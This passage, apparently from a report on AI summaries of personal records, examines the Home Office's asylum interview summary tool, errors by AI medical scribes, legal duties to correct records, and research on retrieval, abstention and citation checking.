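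Critics often repeat that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The figure appears to come from a survey answered by 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first period, in which case it represents six people. Only six caseworkers answered the survey after the second period, too few for the Home Office to include. The survey is also poor evidence for the tool's supporters, because the 77% who said the tool helped them understand a case quickly would be only 20 people.

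A bigger weakness is that the pilot tested a safer arrangement than the one now in use. Its results on time and quality come from cases in which specialists had already removed the worst summaries. Specialists now check only a small sample, which came to 203 summaries between April and July 2026, or about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

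Of those 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed a first review. Specialists then examined 56 that had failed or been flagged, and 30 (15% of the 203) failed this second review. Open Rights Group reports both rates and describes them as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the second review corrected mistakes in the first, 15% is the better estimate. With a random sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 20%, so the live summaries were probably worse than those in the pilot, but perhaps not by much.

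The two rates also measure different things. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's explanation of its marking form, under which a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary omits the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't make it fail. A summary with serious omissions might still fail as not useful for orientation, but one with less obvious omissions could pass. In the pilot, missing information was one of the grounds for removing a summary.

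If every case had a summary and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received about 10,000 bad summaries in those four months, but the inbox for reporting errors received seven messages. As Illingworth notes, people report few problems through any voluntary channel, so the number of messages doesn't measure the error rate. It does suggest that caseworkers either miss most of the errors or don't report them, and that the Home Office can't rely on their reports to find out how well the tool works.

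The government's main defence is that the tool makes no decisions. Norris told Parliament that quality checks on asylum decisions assess whether the caseworker considered all the documents supporting a claim. In October, a Home Office spokesperson repeated that trained caseworkers make the decisions and said the department would publish updated evaluations. That statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED.

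Illingworth sees a contradiction here. He argues that because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record. That goes a little too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and caseworkers in the pilot did describe the summary as a refresher. But they might also have skimmed the transcript, and the Home Office's figures don't show whether they read faster or read less. A better test would be to plant errors in some summaries and count how many caseworkers notice them.

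Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers have no obligation to check the summary against the transcript. A duty to read the transcript would not require this check. If the summary has no references to the transcript, checking one sentence could mean searching 50 pages. A caseworker who reads the summary first may also read the transcript with the summary's version of events in mind, and details the summary left out may then seem unimportant.

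It is unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures do not establish that summaries slow caseworkers down, because the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June. That left fewer cases to decide, and the remaining ones may have been harder.

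As of October 2026, the tool was still in use and no independent body had inspected it. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had asked Open Rights Group for information while planning the next year's inspections, but would not say whether they would include the tool. WIRED identifies the tool's model as GPT-4, which OpenAI told the magazine it would retire in January, but Open Rights Group's documents suggest the model is the later GPT-4o. If the Home Office has to change models, it will need to test the summaries again.

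No published case traces an asylum refusal to a faulty summary. In July 2026, a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child, but WIRED did not say whether either of the Home Office's asylum tools was involved. Such a link would be hard to find because claimants and their lawyers do not see the summaries.

### How a false entry affects a person

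Gefen describes the best-documented case of a false entry and its effects, in which a patient's record wrongly mentioned psychedelic mushrooms. The patient, an Australian woman, told ABC News that she had agreed to AI transcription at her first appointment with a urologist because she did not want to be difficult. After kidney stone surgery in March 2026, she read the urologist's letter to her GP. It stated that she took small doses of mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys.

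The second part of that sentence made the error more dangerous, because a doctor who believed that mushrooms had caused the bleeding might have stopped looking for the real cause. The patient was also receiving workers' compensation and feared that a mention of illegal drugs would damage her case. ABC News did not report that the letter had damaged her case or affected her treatment.

She complained, and the urologist apologised, corrected the letter and promised to review how the practice used AI. The urologist could not work out how the claim had got into the letter, but blamed the "dictation or transcription process". The software may have mistranscribed a word, or a model may have invented the whole remark. The patient's main complaint was that her doctor had evidently not read the letter properly before sending it, which, if true, makes the cause partly human.

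A false entry can also lead to new appointments. Fortune (2025) reported that a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. He assumed the invitation was an administrative mistake. The next day he had a routine blood test, and the nurse asked about the diagnosis. They looked through his medical history together and found the diagnosis in an AI-generated summary.

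The eye test would have done him little harm, but a false diagnosis of diabetes could affect how doctors interpret his symptoms or what an insurer charges him. He discovered the error only because of the screening letter and the nurse's question. Many diagnoses do not lead to a screening invitation, so if a summary had wrongly given him a history of alcohol misuse, he might never have received a letter that made him suspicious.

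Digital Rights Watch, an Australian advocacy group, has collected other examples. One scribe recorded cancer in the wrong breast, and another recorded epilepsy in someone who did not have it. A person falsely recorded as having epilepsy could lose their driving licence. These brief accounts, from a group that campaigns for regulation, show that such errors happen but not how often.

Errors spread when other people receive the record. The urologist's letter was for the GP, who might have copied its contents into a referral years later. Some of the diagnoses that Liu and colleagues planted in hospital records reappeared in the next summary. Elizabeth Deveny, who heads the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, told ABC News that patients often discover mistakes by chance, then struggle to find their source and get them changed.

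AI errors in clinical records could also reach insurers. ABC News found cases in which private health insurers had asked providers for patients' full clinical histories as part of audits. These patients don't choose which entries the insurer reads and may not know what the entries contain. No published case shows that an insurer refused a claim because of an AI error, but few people could tell if one had.

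The same is true of custody, where family courts rely on reports by social workers, who draw on earlier case notes. If the hypothetical woman with the four-entry record had children, a report that gave her a "history of alcohol misuse" could count against her in a dispute with her partner over where they should live. His remark to the triage nurse would then look like independent professional evidence. She could contest it in court, but her denial might sound like a refusal to admit to a drinking problem.

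Publicised cases give a lopsided picture of the errors. Nearly all involve inventions that a patient could simply deny, such as a drug never taken or a disease never diagnosed. Overgeneralisations are much harder to complain about. For example, a summary might say that a man who was depressed for three months after a divorce has "a history of depression". He would struggle to interest a journalist in this, although the phrase could stay in his records longer than an obvious mistake that somebody soon corrects.

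Digital Rights Watch warns that patients may be less open about subjects such as family violence if they know that an AI tool is recording them. That would leave more gaps in the record for a model to fill.

### Duties to keep records accurate and correct them

Data protection law applies to an AI summary of an identifiable person as it does to any other record about them. Under Article 5 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, bearing in mind what it uses the data for. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

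People can also ask for corrections themselves. Article 16 of the UK GDPR gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. The laws that cover the Australian and Ontario cases are similar.

| Law | Accuracy | Requests for correction | Informing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 5, 16 and 19 | Every reasonable step to correct or erase errors | Normally answered within a month | The organisation must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
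| Australia's Privacy Act 1988, Privacy Principles 10 and 13 | Reasonable steps | Reasonable steps to correct; after a refusal, the person can have a statement attached | On request, the organisation must take reasonable steps to tell other organisations the Act covers |
| Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act 2004, sections 11 and 55 | Reasonable steps | Normally answered within 30 days; the provider can refuse to change a professional opinion given in good faith | On request, the provider must tell recipients as far as reasonably possible, unless the correction would make no difference to the person's care or other benefits |

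The British definition covers many overgeneralisations as well as inventions. Entry 2 can be an accurate record of what the hypothetical woman's partner said even if she never drinks. She could add her own statement, but probably could not have the entry deleted. But "History of alcohol misuse" presents his remark as a fact about her, and she would have a strong argument that this is misleading. The same reasoning applies to a summary that turns "?PTSD" into "PTSD".

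Opinions in a patient's record are harder to correct than facts, and an AI scribe's errors can look like opinions. McDonald (2026), in *Lost in 'transcription'*, written for the Australian medical defence organisation MDA National, explains that once a scribe's notes are in the patient's record, the law treats them as the clinician's own, reviewed and approved. If a scribe invents a diagnosis and the doctor files the note unread, the diagnosis therefore looks like the doctor's professional opinion. An Ontario clinic could then try to refuse a correction on the ground that the opinion was given in good faith, even though nobody ever held it. The clinic would have a weak case if the doctor admitted what had happened, but the patient would first need to know that a scribe had written the note.

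Making the clinician responsible is simple, since patients know whom to approach. But it places the whole burden on someone who bought the software to save time and cannot control how it works. Digital Rights Watch wants vendors and medical practices to share the responsibility. The Ontario test partly supports this, because all 20 products made mistakes on the same two recordings before any doctor in the province could have checked the notes.

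These rights are of limited use to asylum seekers, who can correct the transcript of their interview but, according to Alsherif and Deen, can neither see nor correct the summary. British law gives people a general right to obtain the data an organisation holds about them, with exemptions including one for immigration control. A claimant who does not know that a summary exists has little reason to ask for it.

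In March 2026, lawyers at Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers, wrote a legal opinion on the asylum tools for Open Rights Group. They concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by failing to follow the government's own AI guidance, domestic rules and international obligations. They also thought that denying applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries might breach the UK GDPR, and that using the tools might breach public bodies' duty to consider equality. This opinion was commissioned by a campaigning organisation and is not a court ruling.

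The Home Office's reply that caseworkers make the decisions does not fully answer the point about correction, because the duty of accuracy applies to a summary whether or not it determines the outcome. A stronger defence would be that the transcript is the official record and the summary only a temporary guide to it, since the law judges accuracy partly by what an organisation uses the data for. That defence depends on caseworkers reading the transcript and noticing where the summary differs from it, and the Home Office has not published evidence that they do.

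The Information Commission, Britain's data regulator, is investigating a narrower complaint. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint is about the Home Office's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they receive. A ruling could make the tools easier to scrutinise, but it would not settle whether claimants can correct their summaries.

Even after a person has had an error corrected, it may reappear in a summary. Health services usually strike out the original entry or add a note that it was wrong, but keep it visible so that anyone can see what earlier staff believed when they made a decision. A person who opens the file will see both the entry and the correction, but a summarisation tool might include the entry and leave out the correction. If the tool works from selected passages, the search step might not retrieve the correction. Nobody appears to have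 tested how often summaries repeat corrected errors. A clinic could do so by adding corrected errors to test records and checking whether they appear in the summaries.

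## Comparisons of summaries written with and without retrieval

Retrieval can mean a *literature search*, which fetches general knowledge such as research papers and clinical guidelines, or a *record search*, which fetches passages from the person's own file. Some products do both. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that draws on patient data, internal documents and medical literature. Summarising was one of its most common uses in the pilot, and after the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 staff used it over five months.

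Only a record search can show what happened to a particular person. A literature search on the invented woman might return a paper reporting that childhood abuse raises the risk of PTSD, but the paper can't show whether anyone abused her. If the model reads it alongside "difficult childhood" and "?PTSD", it may infer that abuse is the obvious explanation. The summary could then include abuse because it is common among patients like her, and cite the paper as support, even though nobody knows whether it happened to her.

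### Adding medical literature

Literature searches do not reliably help even with general medical questions, where they should be most useful. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 200 questions, with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of American medical licensing exams. Retrieval supplied 16 passages per question from research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical students and doctors in training made 80,482 judgements about the passages, the references and the 800 answers. They used a list of 1,924 facts that good answers needed to include, and followed each fact from the search to the answer.

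Together, the retrieved passages covered only 40.7% of the necessary facts. Just 21.8% of the passages contained any of these facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. More than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were irrelevant, and the cited passages covered only 30.6% of the facts for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no false statements fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of 12 answers. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Llama also left out more of the necessary facts, especially those the search hadn't found, so the retrieved passages seem to have replaced facts it would otherwise have included. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included material from them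 in its answer.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then combined two fixes. The model first answered the question without retrieval, and the software used that answer and its reasoning as the search query. A filter trained on the experts' judgements removed retrieved passages that looked irrelevant. The table shows how accuracy changed, compared with no retrieval, on 1,278 cases from the medical journal *JAMA*.

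| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.7 points | +3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 points | +2.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 points | −1.0 point |

The repairs helped every model, but GPT-5.4 still did no better than it had without retrieval, possibly because its training already covered most of what the search could find. The effect on factuality is less certain. Experts checked Llama's answers to 45 of the cases and judged 91.1% of its statements factual with the repairs, 87.4% with ordinary retrieval and 88.8% without retrieval, but differences of this size could be due to chance. In the 27 cases where experts also checked the sources, 36.3% of the passages Llama cited were still irrelevant after the repairs.

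Using a model's first answer as the search query would be risky for a personal history. In one child's case, the model's first answer was a guess of parvovirus infection, so the search focused on parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. If a model guessed from "difficult childhood" that the woman had been abused, the software would search for material about abuse.

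These results do not count against searching a patient's record. As Kim, Sohn and colleagues point out, the record contains information that no model could have learned in training, and their benchmarks hardly test the use of such information.

*Faithful by Design* (Robert Williams, 2026) compares AI-written summaries produced with and without a literature search. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the registry entries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The models wrote one set of 1,800 summaries from the entries alone. For a second set, the prompt also included ten related research abstracts and told the models to use them only as background. A small language model then estimated whether each summary sentence followed from the registry entry.

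With the abstracts, the share of sentences that passed rose by 1.3 percentage points. For ten-sentence summaries, that is about one more supported sentence in every eight summaries. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but with 1,800 pairs of summaries even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and few readers would notice an improvement this small.

It is also unclear whether the abstracts reduced unsupported claims, the most common error. One annotator marked 51 of the summaries written without abstracts on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average mark, 1.55, was for avoiding unsupported claims. The automatic score had almost no correlation with these marks (−0.06), because a summary can still score well with a plausible addition that does not contradict the trial. The abstracts could therefore have removed or added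 unsupported claims without changing the score much.

### How a search of the person's record can go wrong

Retrieval software splits a patient's notes into passages, and the size of these passages varies widely. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Chouhan and Gertz, 2025) used single sentences. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) used overlapping passages of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

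When notes are split into short passages, a search for "alcohol use" is more likely to return the partner's remark without the woman's denial, because a sentence such as "She denies it" does not mention alcohol. Dates are also easy to lose, because they usually appear at the top of a note. Software can avoid this by storing the date with every passage.

Another remedy is to find a short passage and then give the model the whole note it came from. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving the model only the short passages, using American hospital notes. Whole notes generally worked better for questions that drew on several notes, particularly with smaller models, while short passages worked better when one note held the answer. A life history draws on many notes, so this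 result favours whole notes for summarising one.

The search may also miss a mention because of its wording. A keyword search for "alcohol use" cannot find "drinks a lot", which shares no words with the query. A search by meaning probably can, but it may rank the remark below many other passages. AlMannaa and colleagues combined the two methods by adding up a score from each ranking:

> score = 1/(c + rank by keywords) + 1/(c + rank by meaning)

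The constant c, often set at 60, stops the top few places from dominating the combined score. If the partner's remark ranks second by meaning but does not appear in the keyword ranking, it scores 1/62, or about 0.016. A template line reading "Alcohol use: not assessed" that ranks 15th on both lists would score 2/75, or about 0.027, so this empty line would rank above the only statement about her drinking. AlMannaa and colleagues had another model re-rank the combined list, which might correct such a mistake.

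The choice of queries matters too. Myers and colleagues used one short query for each task, such as "What are the patient's diagnoses?" *CLI-RAG* (2025) describes a system that writes progress notes from 15 types of hospital document. It uses a set of clinical questions to choose the most promising types, then searches within them. If none of the questions covers bereavement, such a system might leave out the woman's loss even though the file records it clearly.

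The software also needs a cut-off for how many passages it passes on. Chouhan and Gertz measured what is lost at different cut-offs, using 20 patient questions with up to 54 sentences of notes each. The shared task's organisers had labelled the sentences essential to an answer.

| Sentences retrieved | Share of essential sentences found | Share of retrieved sentences that were essential |
|---|---|---|
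| 3 | 32% | 53% |
| 10 | 71% | 43% |
| 15 | 81% | 38% |
| 20 | 89% | 35% |
| All (up to 54) | 100% | 33% |

Even when it retrieved 20 sentences, the search missed about one in nine essential sentences. In a personal history, the missing sentence could easily be a denial or a statement that a problem had ended.

An old note can also outrank its correction. Search by meaning usually ranks passages by their similarity to the query, regardless of when they were written or whether they still hold. If the woman had the triage entry corrected, the correction might read "Entry of 2019 amended at patient's request". A search for "alcohol use" would rank that far below the original remark. Copying makes this worse, because seven copies of the remark could take up seven places on a short list of results.

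Restricting the model to recent notes would catch new corrections but lose much of the person's past. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial doctor–patient conversations based on real hospital records. When a small model, Qwen3 8B, received only the latest conversations, it correctly answered 83.8% of questions about the last few hospital stays, but 36.1% of questions that relied on evidence more than 20 stays old. With the best record search, it correctly answered 61.1% of the questions that relied on this older evidence.

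A more promising approach is to build time into the search. *EHR-RAG* (2026) does this for structured hospital data and reports that it predicts long stays and readmissions better than ordinary retrieval does, with GPT-5 in both cases. But predicting a readmission is a different task from noticing that somebody has withdrawn a statement.

The last danger is that the model treats absence from the search results as absence from the record. If the search returns no passage about an assessment for PTSD, the file may contain no letter from the clinic, or the search may have missed it. Either way, the model would have no grounds to write "No assessment took place", but it could accurately write "The search found no assessment", which would show the reader where to look next.

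A common cause of unsupported answers is a search that misses the relevant document. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that answered questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Reviewers checked 96 of its answers and found 18 that had no support in the retrieved documents. In about 15 of the 18, the search had not returned the necessary document. In the others, the model had the right document but did not use it.

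### Record searches compared with the whole record

A developer can avoid these problems by giving the model the entire record, and for a short file there is little reason to do anything else. When Chouhan and Gertz gave Llama 3.3 70B every sentence, it scored 0.35 on a combined measure of relevance and correct evidence, compared with 0.36 using their best search. The task organisers also scored 0.36 by supplying every sentence, though with a different prompt.

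Some patient charts are too long for a model to read at once, and models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text. Myers and colleagues cite research showing that nearly one in five patients who arrive at an emergency department has a chart of more than 200,000 words, about the length of *Moby-Dick*.

More text can lower accuracy even when it includes the answer. AlMannaa and colleagues asked four models questions that drew on several notes, giving them either the relevant notes alone or the patient's full set. Three of the four did better with only the relevant notes. QwQ 32B scored 82.0 out of 100 for correctness with the relevant notes and 75.5 with all of them. No real search finds exactly the right notes every time, so this comparison shows the most that better selection could achieve.

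Several studies have compared searching a patient's record with giving the model as much of the record as it can take in. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, with nine models and 508 questions about 68 patients at Stanford. The table shows one of the larger gains from retrieval in that study, alongside results from two others.

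| Test | Measure | As much of the record as fits | Record search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moll and colleagues, 100 German patients | Agreement with specialists' answers | 75.8% | 71.5% with one search; 75.4% with repeated searches |
| Moll and colleagues, 20 American patients | Agreement with specialists' answers | 74.1% | 79.2% with one search; 77.9% with repeated searches |
| Cahoon and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Share of expected facts included | 43% | 61% |
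| Akinrele and colleagues, average of four small models | Correct answers to answerable questions | 44.8% | 61.9% with passages; 63.1% with passages and extracted facts |

The gap in the last row is misleading because one of the four models, Mistral 7B, produced a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions when given the full history, and Akinrele and colleagues counted every failure as an error. Without Mistral, the averages are 57.4% for the full history and 61.8% for the best search, so the advantage of search is much smaller.

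Retrieval and long context performed similarly with stronger models. Cahoon and colleagues found that a search by meaning matched or beat long context in the share of expected facts it produced, while using 69% fewer tokens. This cuts costs substantially, but accuracy improved mainly for cheaper models. That may matter to a council or clinic that can only run a small model on its own computers.

Myers and colleagues found that how much retrieval helped depended heavily on the task. They tested three models on records from real hospital stays, 200 for each task. When the models had to list every scan, 60 retrieved passages, about 8,000 tokens, produced scores several times higher than the same amount of text from the most recent notes. These scores came within 6 points of those for long context, which used up to 128,000 tokens. This is the clearest case of retrieval reducing errors when models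 work from a patient's own record. Scans are scattered across a hospital stay, but the notes name them in predictable words, so a search finds them easily.

Retrieval also helped with antibiotics. It identified the drugs slightly better than long context did, and did nearly as well on the dates when patients took them. For the main diagnoses, retrieval did slightly worse than the same amount of recent notes, probably because doctors repeat current diagnoses in each new note, so recent notes already contain most of them. In a personal history, staff may repeat a current diagnosis every week, while a bereavement in 2014, like a scan, may appear in only one old note.

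Questions about change over time were difficult with either approach. AlMannaa and colleagues used another model to sort 185 long-record questions by type, then compared scores. The full record did better on 54% of the questions about change over time, and retrieval did better on 37%. For questions about a patient's condition or discharge instructions, retrieval did better on 62% and the full record on 28%. Cahoon and colleagues found that when a question required evidence from several visits, the share of expected facts in the answers fell by 12 percentage points with long context, 13 with a search by meaning and 14 with a keyword search.

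One of their examples shows how such an omission can mislead. A patient came to hospital with stomach pain, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to describe the patient's history of pancreatitis from the most recent notes that fitted. It reported two earlier attacks caused by alcohol but left out two later admissions when a blood test for pancreatitis was normal. Everything it reported was in the record, but a doctor reading the answer might be too quick to diagnose another attack. A summary of the invented woman's file could mislead in the same way if it repeated her partner's remark and left out later notes that she rarely drank.

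Retrieval has fixed errors of this kind in other cases. When Claude Opus 4.7 worked from the latest notes for a patient with a bone marrow disease, it contradicted itself about whether a recent biopsy existed. With semantic search, it found the biopsy report, which described normal marrow function. The longer prompt had also contained this evidence, but repeated text and unclear dates made it hard to pick out.

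Cahoon and colleagues checked the answers to a sample of 50 questions and found that 99.2% of the stated facts were in the record, so there were few invented facts for retrieval to prevent. Omissions were much more common. Even the best combination of model and method left out about a quarter of the expected facts, though some of those omissions reflect strict marking. When the researchers accepted other reasonable readings of a question, the share of expected facts included rose by 12 percentage points on average.

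The 99.2% figure probably does not hold for sparse records. The researchers built every benchmark question from facts in the patient's notes, so they did not test questions that the notes could not answer.

Some newer systems, called *agentic*, let the model plan a series of searches and search again if the evidence seems incomplete. Evidence on them conflicts. Moll and colleagues found 79.6% agreement between an agentic system and specialists, about four percentage points higher than with either repeated searches or the full record. On the hardest questions, the lead over the full record was nine points. Cahoon and colleagues found that, with Claude Opus 4.7, an agentic system included 8 percentage points fewer of the expected facts than long context did.

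This may be because the Stanford system relied on keyword searches, whereas the myeloma system had written procedures for each type of question. Without those procedures, the myeloma system's agreement with specialists fell to 76.6%, and most of its advantage disappeared. Haematologists can write a procedure for establishing whether a cancer has progressed, but it would be harder to write one for establishing whether somebody's childhood was abusive. A summariser should not try to decide that anyway.

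Even the myeloma system's mistakes were more serious than disagreements between specialists. Its error rate of 12.2% was close to the 13.6% rate at which specialists initially disagreed, but the senior haematologist judged 58% of its errors clinically significant, compared with 19% of the disagreements.

Nearly all these tests used questions, which specify what to look for. *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* also included hospital discharge summaries written by freely available models. Retrieval reduced hallucination in some cases, but the models still had trouble tracking changes in a patient's condition. No one appears to have compared summaries written with and without retrieval for social work files or asylum interviews.

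### When the passages do not settle the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when a search works but returns nothing that answers the question. It defines a set of passages as *sufficient context* for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are not sufficient. Applying the definition does not require knowing the true answer, so software can do it before the model writes anything.

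In the invented record, for example, Entry 4 is sufficient to answer "Did anyone suspect PTSD?" but not "Does she have PTSD?" Entry 2 is sufficient to answer "What did her partner say about her drinking?" but not "Does she misuse alcohol?", because the two people in the entry contradict each other.

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label whether passages were sufficient to answer a question, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used the model to sort questions from three public benchmarks, mostly about general knowledge. Larger models usually answered correctly when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient.

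Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer when the retrieved passages contain the answer. But Joren and colleagues suggest that retrieved passages may make a model more confident even when they do not contain the answer.

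Even when the context was insufficient, models answered 35–62% of questions correctly by drawing on their training, combining partial clues or guessing. Blocking all answers based on insufficient context would lose many good answers to general-knowledge questions. A stricter rule would lose far fewer useful answers about a private person's history, because a correct answer without enough context would nearly always be a lucky guess.

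For general questions, Joren and colleagues propose combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model turns the two into a score, and the software withholds answers that score below a chosen threshold. For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 10 of its 30 lowest-scoring answers are correct. Withholding those 30 answers raises accuracy from 60% to 71% (50 of 70), but it also removes 10 correct answers. In the experiments, the method raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

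Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on patients' records, but Akinrele and colleagues ran a related test in 2026. Of their 1,000 questions, 286 assumed something the patient's history did not support. An equivalent question about the invented woman would be "Which treatment did the clinic choose after diagnosing her PTSD?" A good answer would point out that the record contains no such diagnosis.

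The four small models mostly accepted the false assumption. They responded correctly to 14.8% of these questions when they had the full history, and to 28.7% to 33.5% when they used record search, depending on which of the three kinds they used. Retrieval roughly doubled the success rate, but about two thirds of the answers were still wrong. The exact figures are uncertain because the LLM judge that marked the answers agreed with a second judge on only 78.7% of all answers.

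The improvement may come from shorter prompts rather than better evidence. Models given only the most recent conversations, with no search, responded correctly to 30.7% of the questions, about the same as with retrieval. All these set-ups used a much shorter prompt than the full history. A long file probably contains more material that resembles the false assumption in a question, and the questions were deliberately based on similar events in the same patient's history.

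This result is compatible with Joren and colleagues' finding because the two studies used different baselines. Joren and colleagues compared retrieval with no evidence and found that it made models more willing to answer. Akinrele and colleagues compared retrieval with the full history and found that it made small models somewhat better at rejecting a false assumption. In both experiments, models often answered when they should have abstained.

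Neither experiment tested summaries, and Joren and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they summarise. A developer could adapt the sufficiency check by turning each heading of a template into specific questions. Before the model wrote under "Mental health", the software would check whether the passages establish a diagnosis of PTSD. The passages about the invented woman do not, so the software could instruct the model to report the nurse's query and its date, and to add that the search found no assessment.

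## Tests of whether citations support the claims

A model can retrieve the right passages and still misreport them or cite the wrong ones. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, displaying a citation often shows only that the source exists. Even a source that supports the claim may be inadequate for the reader's purpose. In the invented woman's file, entry 2 supports the statement that her partner said she "drinks a lot", but a professional has to judge whether one disputed remark is an adequate basis for a custody report.

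### Three ways to attach a citation

Many systems have the model cite passages as it writes, using the labels on the passages in its prompt. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods that rely on outside evidence, found that 58% retrieve the evidence before writing. Another 20%, mainly in tasks such as summarisation, receive it with the request. The software can compare each label with the list it supplied and reject any that doesn't exist. Citations that led to no real source were a serious problem before systems had a search step. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that early versions of ChatGPT often produced broken links and invented titles. Checking the labels guarantees that a citation leads to a real passage, but not that the passage supports the claim.

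Other systems add citations after the summary is written, by looking for a passage that matches each statement. This works on any summary, including one that a person wrote, and it can flag statements that match nothing. But these systems match by resemblance, and a wrong claim about a person often resembles something in the file. For example, entry 2 is the closest match for "history of alcohol misuse".

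In the third method, software or a model copies relevant sentences from the record word for word, and the system writes only from those quotations. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes such a system. A simple text search can confirm that each quotation appears in the record, which rules out invented ones. If the summary consists entirely of quotations, every word in it comes from the record. If a model rewrites them as prose, however, it can still drop a denial or a question mark.

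Even an exact quotation can mislead if it is too short. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that citations may leave out content a reader needs, particularly whom or what the cited sentence is about. A highlight that covers only "drinks a lot" doesn't show that the woman's partner said it, and in a family's file the reader might not know whose drinking it describes.

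The evidence conflicts on whether to cite during or after writing. Chouhan and Gertz gave Llama 3.3 70B every sentence of the notes for 20 patient questions and compared the citations in its answers with the sentences annotators considered essential. Of the citations the model made as it wrote, 54% were to essential sentences, compared with 35% of those that software added afterwards by measuring similarity in wording and meaning.

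Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found the opposite on general, scientific and fact-checking questions, mostly with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Two library specialists judged that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those in which the model cited as it wrote. These averages combine methods with and without retrieval. Some of the methods that added citations afterwards also searched again and verified each claim, unlike the software Chouhan and Gertz used. This extra searching and checking may therefore matter more than whether citations are added during or after writing.

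### Citation precision and citation recall

Researchers usually measure support with two fractions.

> Citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations
>
> Citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations ÷ all claims

The faulty summary of the invented record makes four claims and cites one entry for each. Only the citation for the bereavement supports its claim, so precision and recall are both 25%.

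The two measures diverge when the number of citations changes.

| Version of the summary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty summary as written | 1/4 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |
| The same four claims, with a citation only for the bereavement | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| The same four claims, each citing all four entries | 1/16 = 6% | 1/4 = 25% |
| The bereavement claim alone, with its citation | 1/1 = 100% | 1/1 = 100% |
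| Faithful summary | 4/4 = 100% | 8/9 = 89% |

A developer who reported only precision could reach 100% by removing the citations from the three bad claims. The fourth version leaves out almost everything but still scores perfectly on both measures, because neither counts omissions.

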